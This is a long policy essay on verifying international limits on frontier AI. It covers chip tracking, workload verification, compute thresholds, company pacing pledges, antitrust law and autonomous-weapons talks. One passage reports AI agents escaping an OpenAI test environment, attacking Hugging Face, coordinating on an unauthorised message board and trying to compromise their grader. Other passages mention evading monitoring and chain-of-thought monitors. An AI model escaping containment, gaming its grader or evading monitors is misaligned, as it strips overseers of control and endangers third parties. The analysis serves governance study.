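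Exporters can already search company filings for a buyer's links to blacklisted firms and check whether its stated use for the chips fits its known business. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers the search useful before a sale but notes that it cannot track chips afterwards. Engineers have proposed tracking them through location verification, in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known place. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several such computers can narrow down the chip's location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses the cost and value of these methods for enforcing American export controls.

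Barnett would require location checks on the next generation of chips and make the checks impossible to turn off, since a check that could be turned off would not prove where a chip is. The checks are not very intrusive for companies because they reveal a chip's location but not what it is doing. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them access over the internet instead. That would keep chips in places that are easy to inspect, but it would make small companies more dependent on the cloud providers that already own most of the world's AI computing power.

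### Telling training from inference

Once chips are in declared sites, inspectors can watch them closely. A draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book allows for continuous monitoring, and its *Article VII* lists possible methods. Tamper-proof cameras and inspectors could be on site from the first day. The inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work elsewhere to check the declaration.

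Training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic. During training, thousands of chips work on a single model and keep exchanging updates to its weights. During inference for customers, small groups of chips can handle separate requests with little communication between groups. But an operator might disguise one as the other, and some training now consists largely of running a model and rewarding its better answers. Traffic and power readings alone may therefore not show whether chips are being used for training or inference.

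A more reliable method is to repeat a sample of the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that capture the data passing between chips. The operator keeps the full record and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each part, so that they would notice any later change. Inspectors then choose parts at random. A sealed computer with no outside connection repeats those calculations and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about the same design, explains that neither side has to trust the other's processors, because several different machines would repeat each calculation and physical monitoring would stop secrets from leaving the room.

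Random sampling can catch fairly small violations. If 1% of the records are false and each check of a false record would expose it, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 100 chips. Running at half their top speed, 100 chips would take nearly eight months to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could spread their 3,000 checks over those months, at about 13 a day.

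This calculation's weak point is its assumption that each check works. The same computation can give slightly different results on AI chips, because the chips may add numbers in a different order each time. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to allow, and an operator could try to hide forbidden work within that margin. Baker and colleagues list testing for deceptive code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

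Chips could instead keep a secure log of their own activity. This would give inspectors the clearest view, and some of the necessary features are already common because they protect against hackers. But Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a log from a chip designed in California. Baker and colleagues also warn that countries might have to replace insecure chips. Taps and sensors would work with chips already installed.

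Engineers have begun to test some of these methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more informative than a developer's own demonstration. Monitoring a rack is still much easier than monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips when a government is trying to cheat.

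According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants for groups developing it, the technology described in Plan A's verification supplement would take one or two years to get ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

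A strict halt is therefore easier to verify today than a mild one. Inspectors need no new technology to see that a building is drawing no power. But a strict halt would deprive AI companies of nearly all their income and their customers of the service, so most governments would refuse it. The technical research matters mainly because it could make a milder, more acceptable agreement as easy to verify as a strict halt.

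Inspectors would need to see much more if someone had already trained a dangerous model. They would have to know which models each data centre was running or what users were asking those models to do, which would intrude on millions of people as well as a few companies. They would also have to find much smaller groups of chips, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

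### Finding banned research

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because many good ideas start in small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to be sure an idea works have to use more chips, which makes them more likely to be caught.

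Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most useful for finding secret projects. Both are available now. A treaty could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion. A researcher in a secret state project would risk much more than a banker does, so Scher suggests also offering asylum to the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could interview researchers too, as they are already allowed to interview staff at chemical plants. Lie detectors would help less because scientists have not shown that the tests reliably identify liars.

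These methods depend on somebody knowing about the project and being willing to talk. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit many of the best without anyone noticing. But the Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme until two of its scientists defected.

An agreement could place full-time auditors inside companies that declare their work, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI companies have begun to discuss similar embedded evaluators. Scher prefers automated checks, in which an AI model reads a company's code and alerts a person only if it finds signs of banned research. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code, but inspectors would need proof that the model had examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

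Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run to see whether it used a new method. A secret team might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use a monitored data centre to apply that method at scale. These reviews would not stop a team with a hidden data centre large enough to both develop and apply the method.

Some of the other proposals are much more intrusive. Employers might have to record what researchers do on their computers, or make them work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A whistleblower programme carries much less of this risk and is one of the easiest proposals to set up.

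If AI models could do research by themselves, a secret project would need chips but hardly any scientists, and the interviews and whistleblowers that work today would lose much of their value. Monitoring a model raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, but a model is easier to copy and hide, and it will not defect. AI models already do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so interviews and whistleblowers may be most useful now.

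### Why a fixed threshold would weaken

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. Each chip has a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, but large programs rarely use more than about half of that. At half speed, the 16 chips would need about 15 days to reach the draft's approval limit of 10^22 operations and about four years to reach its ban at 10^24.

But as algorithms improve, a given ability takes less computing power to reach. If the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, it falls 36-fold in two years, and a run of 10^24 operations would then match a run of 3.6 × 10^25 today. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress and compares the results with a run of 10^26, which is enough to train many of today's best models.

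| Yearly fall in computing power needed | What a 10^24 run will match in two years | Time until a 10^24 run matches 10^26 today | Time until 16 H100s could match 10^26 today in a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

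Nobody knows which row is right. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, based on the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, with 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The higher figures also count improvements made after pretraining. They measure how much less compute developers need each year to match a capability that already exists, and some of that reduction may come from copying the outputs of stronger models. The last column is the least certain, because some of the most important new methods help large training runs more than small ones.

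If progress is sixfold a year, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to about 2.8 × 10^22 after two years to keep the same limit on ability. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in 40 days. To make an unmonitored group of chips take four years to reach the threshold again, governments would have to cut the unmonitored allowance from 16 chips to less than half a chip, so inspectors would have to find every H100 in the world. A treaty that limits computing power can therefore work for a few years at most unless it also slows research.

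Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a 90% cut would reduce yearly improvement from sixfold to about 20%. It would then take 26 years, instead of 2.6, before a 10^24 run could match a 10^26 run today. This delay is the strongest argument for restricting research despite the intrusion, but the argument fails if AI models can replace the missing researchers.

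Disclosures from Anthropic have made fixed thresholds look even weaker. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 for large developers.

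backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on counting computing power, especially Plan A, which would publish new algorithms for everyone to use. One reply pointed out that "most" models may not include Anthropic's largest. It also argued that the effect on an agreement depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities turn out to need, which the disclosure does not reveal.

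Negotiators could limit something other than computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before its later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

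Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. Together these should track the danger better than a count of operations. But they would also give governments more to dispute, and inspectors would need access to the models as well as the chips.

### Which losses would be permanent

Barnett asks whether governments that do nothing now could still restrain AI if they changed their minds later. The paper identifies 15 developments that would make this harder or impossible and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them.

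| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Too many untracked chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many small sites; the failure of research bans; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
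| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

All five of the almost irreversible losses involve knowledge or software. Governments cannot make an algorithm secret again once it is widely known, whereas they can reverse a decision about inspectors or fix a faulty monitoring device. A company that had trained a dangerous model also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because normal training creates many copies and the weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive.

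These losses can also reinforce one another. Untracked chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because each chip can then do more. If companies learn to train large models across many small sites, the chips that inspectors chose to ignore become useful to anyone breaking the agreement. Barnett suggests governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but either measure would bring more people under inspection.

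People might not notice when it became too late to check compliance, because researchers cannot say how many missing chips are too many or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor them. None of these steps would limit AI development by itself. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and concedes that governments willing to accept much less certainty would have less use for these measures. But even a government that only wanted to control the pace of AI development would need to know where most of the chips were.

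### Military data centres

Military data centres are the hardest case. They may hold war plans, intelligence files and models that choose targets, so a state has good reason to keep inspectors out even if it is obeying the treaty. Barnett notes that each country would have to show its rivals that such sites contained no large stock of untracked chips. If a government could not do so, its rivals would be unable to tell whether it was complying.

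The hidden site would not have to be enormous. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in less than three days and one of 10^26 in under eight months. They would need roughly 15 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, about as much as 12,000 American homes use. Satellite images might show a new building with that much cooling equipment, and analysts could study its power lines. They would find it harder to tell what the building was for if it stood on a base that already had other computers.

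Barnett suggests that satellite images, power analysis and chip purchase records could partly replace visits to sensitive sites. Purchase records may be the most useful, because inspectors could count the chips entering a country without learning what its army does with them. If they could account for nearly every chip outside the army, the army could have no more than the remainder. This works for chips made from now on, but not for military stockpiles built up before the agreement.

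Keeping large training runs out of military sites, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would still require checking that those sites run models but don't train them. Baker and colleagues' network taps could in principle do this without revealing what a model was used for. An army would have to believe that the taps did not leak, and its rival would have to believe that they recorded everything. The START treaties let American and Soviet inspectors into nuclear weapons sites despite deep mistrust, but those inspectors were counting missiles, whereas reading an AI system's internal traffic could reveal how the system works.

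Weapons that carry their own AI are an even less promising target. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable approaches to checking other kinds of AI agreement but predicts that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. An agreement on frontier training could leave these devices out, since nobody trains frontier models on the chips in a drone.

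### How much doubt to accept

Sacks's claim is weakest for large training projects outside the armed forces, which need thousands of chips from a few suppliers and buildings that are hard to hide. It is strongest for small-scale research and secret military sites, where even supporters of a treaty admit that current methods could miss a violation. The time a hidden project needs to become dangerous also matters, because whistleblowers and spies would have many chances to expose it over ten years but few over six months.

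Some Chinese experts don't think verification is hopeless. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, discusses ways to check AI commitments through oversight of companies, technical proof and computing infrastructure. The researchers say these methods vary in maturity and that officials and companies would have to help work out which are acceptable. Beijing might still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would be more likely to accept a method that Chinese engineers had helped design and test than an American one. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up such research now, before anyone has agreed on what to verify.

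Inspections that give more assurance can also expose more secrets, so better technology would not end the argument over them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI makes this problem worse. Better software for analysing inspection data can find more violations, but it can also infer more about the inspected country from the same data. Governments may respond by sharing less with inspectors, which would renew doubts about compliance that opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections.

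Intelligence agencies also make mistakes. They underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 2003 American and British agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If a treaty allowed members to bomb an illegal data centre, a false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed violation.

How much doubt to accept is therefore a political decision. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement showed how many inspections were enough. The two governments eventually left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the kinds they could detect from a distance. Negotiators could simplify an AI agreement in the same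 way by leaving out small-scale research. But that research could improve algorithms, and every improvement would weaken a limit on training, whereas underground tests did not weaken the ban on tests in the air.

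## What AI companies have pledged and done

Companies can promise restraint without a treaty, and what they do afterwards is evidence of how strong the commercial incentive is. In February 2023, OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was becoming increasingly cautious about building and releasing models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training anything stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he founded his own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI).

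At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed more formally to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Most published a framework of some kind by the February 2025 deadline. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that such promises were often vague, but defended them as first drafts that companies could improve quickly. Companies could also loosen their promises, and in April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

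### A statement, an accident and a plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, and IFP's figure of more than 1,300 is probably a later count. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they were asking for help because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

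The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But The AI Daily Brief notes that only days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The two requests are in tension because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

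The same month, OpenAI lost control of some of its models during a test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was measuring their skill at exploiting software flaws. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed only after the attack. The company then paused some of its training. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

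In his first essay on pacing, published on September 12, Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

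The first of his plan's three steps is to embed evaluators in AI companies, with desks, access badges and company laptops, much as regulators place supervisors inside large banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. For example, they might agree that once a model can break into computers at a certain rate, it must pass specified safety tests before anyone develops it further. They could also limit training compute or the use of AI in AI research.

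The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei expects a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest to agree on. Tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argues that such a limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. However, those caps limited weapons that both sides already had in excess.

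Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. At the end of September, all four companies signed the White House accord, along with Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

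Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common testing method or auditor. One company's clean audit may therefore mean something quite different from another's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What evaluators inside Anthropic found

The nonprofit evaluation group METR gave outsiders their first detailed look at the speed of progress inside a frontier company. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, gives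 METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If progress is twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company may have had good commercial or security reasons. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back because each can quickly see whether the other is racing, and a redacted report gives rivals less information.

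The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has hired another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it will presumably want Anthropic to renew the contract. A government could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for their work.

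### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

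Anthropic will also try a *waiting period*. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the period. He would also let the government block a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities.

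Even a short, fixed wait before a company uses each new model for research can slow development, by a larger percentage the faster development is going. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research, so the next four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days. If the company waits 14 days before using each model, research continues at the old speed for those two weeks, which adds seven days to each later model. The second model then takes 67 days instead of 60 (12% longer), and the fourth takes 22 instead of 15 (47% longer).

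*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones. The table gives the median delays.

| | Fully automated AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

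The estimates for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume the company keeps the wait in place throughout the takeoff. The possible outcomes vary widely around all these medians.

Anthropic's six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and can apply what it learns to the model when training starts.

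Amodei could also be right to call the same delay "very substantial". A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, while the delay hardly changes when someone builds a dangerous model. In that case, one company's restraint does very little for everyone else's safety, apart from whatever its security staff fix in the meantime.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international deal. Amodei says little about international coordination in the second essay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longest wait Amodei proposes would last months. The project wrote Plan A and campaigns for an international deal, so it is not a neutral judge of whether one company's steps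 are enough.

### OpenAI's moving limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold and, at the first one, mainly that people could still monitor what their models were doing.

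They would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which expresses a model's error in predicting text on a different scale from pretraining loss. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Kaplan's objection to limits on loss applies to perplexity too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

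Eight days earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed that companies stop at a common limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone was a successor to current tools that monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reports that the proposal left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. Altman and Brockman also do not settle how to enforce a limit.

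A common limit would remove the reward for being first to pass it. Companies could still race to reach it, and the first to get there would gain the most from raising it. Much would therefore depend on who could raise the limit. Altman and Brockman leave that decision to "society".

OpenAI presents its own conduct as an argument for common standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during the pause. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report linking the pause to a series of security incidents, so the pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it would be if nothing had gone wrong.

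### Releases, listings and lobbying

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* records that OpenAI announced Astra, a model it had stopped work on after the July incident. Google released four new models after Hassabis endorsed a version of Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

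None of this strictly breaks a promise, because pacing does not mean stopping, and a company has to train a model before releasing it. Anthropic has also held products back. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. But since September the companies have mostly slowed work that customers cannot see and kept selling new models. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin.

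Anthropic had already disclosed its delay in October, listing it in its prospectus as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches takes this as good evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's second essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. OpenAI had said in September that it would not go public this year while it worked on safety. This may be a larger sacrifice, but OpenAI could also have had other reasons to wait.

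Lobbying is further evidence of what companies want, because they can ask for different things in public and in private. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department seek a halt to a model, and only by convincing a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would weaken a California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

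Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that an agency should be able to block training as well as release. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have drafted the October bill as something Congress could pass. The essay doesn't mention a sponsor or bill text for the proposed waiting period. Until Anthropic lobbies for a waiting period, the October draft is better evidence of what it has been willing to put political effort into.

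### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes a private agreement among AI companies risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a safety defense would then be unlikely to succeed. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

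In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court ruled that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

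A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection. The government also withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by this summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

On September 18, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei wrote that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies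 knew the legal risk, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. If such a suit succeeded, executives would have good reason to stop discussing restraint in public.

The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Amodei asked for a narrow one for certain safety conversations, while Lehane saw no need for one just to talk about safety. Several experts agree with Lehane, because the authorities have said that competitors may share information on cybersecurity. An agreement on timing is a harder case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce debate *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether the law should treat a safety-driven slowdown as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection.

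Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Lawmakers have also resisted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

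Some measures avoid the problem because they don't require companies to make agreements with their rivals. A company can delay its own model or give evaluators access without anyone's permission. If a law requires every company to wait 90 days, the companies that obey it have not made such an agreement. The same would be true if each government carried out an international agreement through its own laws.

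### Who would gain from the rules

Critics on the left and right think the leading companies want rules that would protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* expects pacing to create a cartel, because established companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

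The leading companies also have financial ties to one another. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in one quarter. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Alphabet's subsidiary Google. Investors with such stakes might not mind if the companies competed less.

Amodei can reply that his rules would apply only at or near the frontier and so spare most start-ups. But the rules would still burden a company trying to catch up, and a slowdown would give today's leaders longer to profit from their existing models. OpenAI would benefit from a limit measured by a number it has tracked for years. Google and Cohere also have interests, since a company that is gaining ground or sells itself as an alternative to the leaders has reason to oppose a slowdown.

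A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. A more useful test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it and that someone else could enforce. Amodei's proposed law would pass that test if Congress enacted it with independent evaluators and a waiting period that companies could not shorten. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not yet pass, because the company decides which research counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check.

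## Talks on military uses of AI

Company pledges do not bind armies. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, one military use of AI, since 2013. These talks are the longest test so far of what diplomacy can achieve where the military incentive to develop AI is strong.

A *lethal autonomous weapons system* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, such as the guns warships have carried for decades that track and shoot down incoming missiles by radar once a sailor switches them on.

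### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

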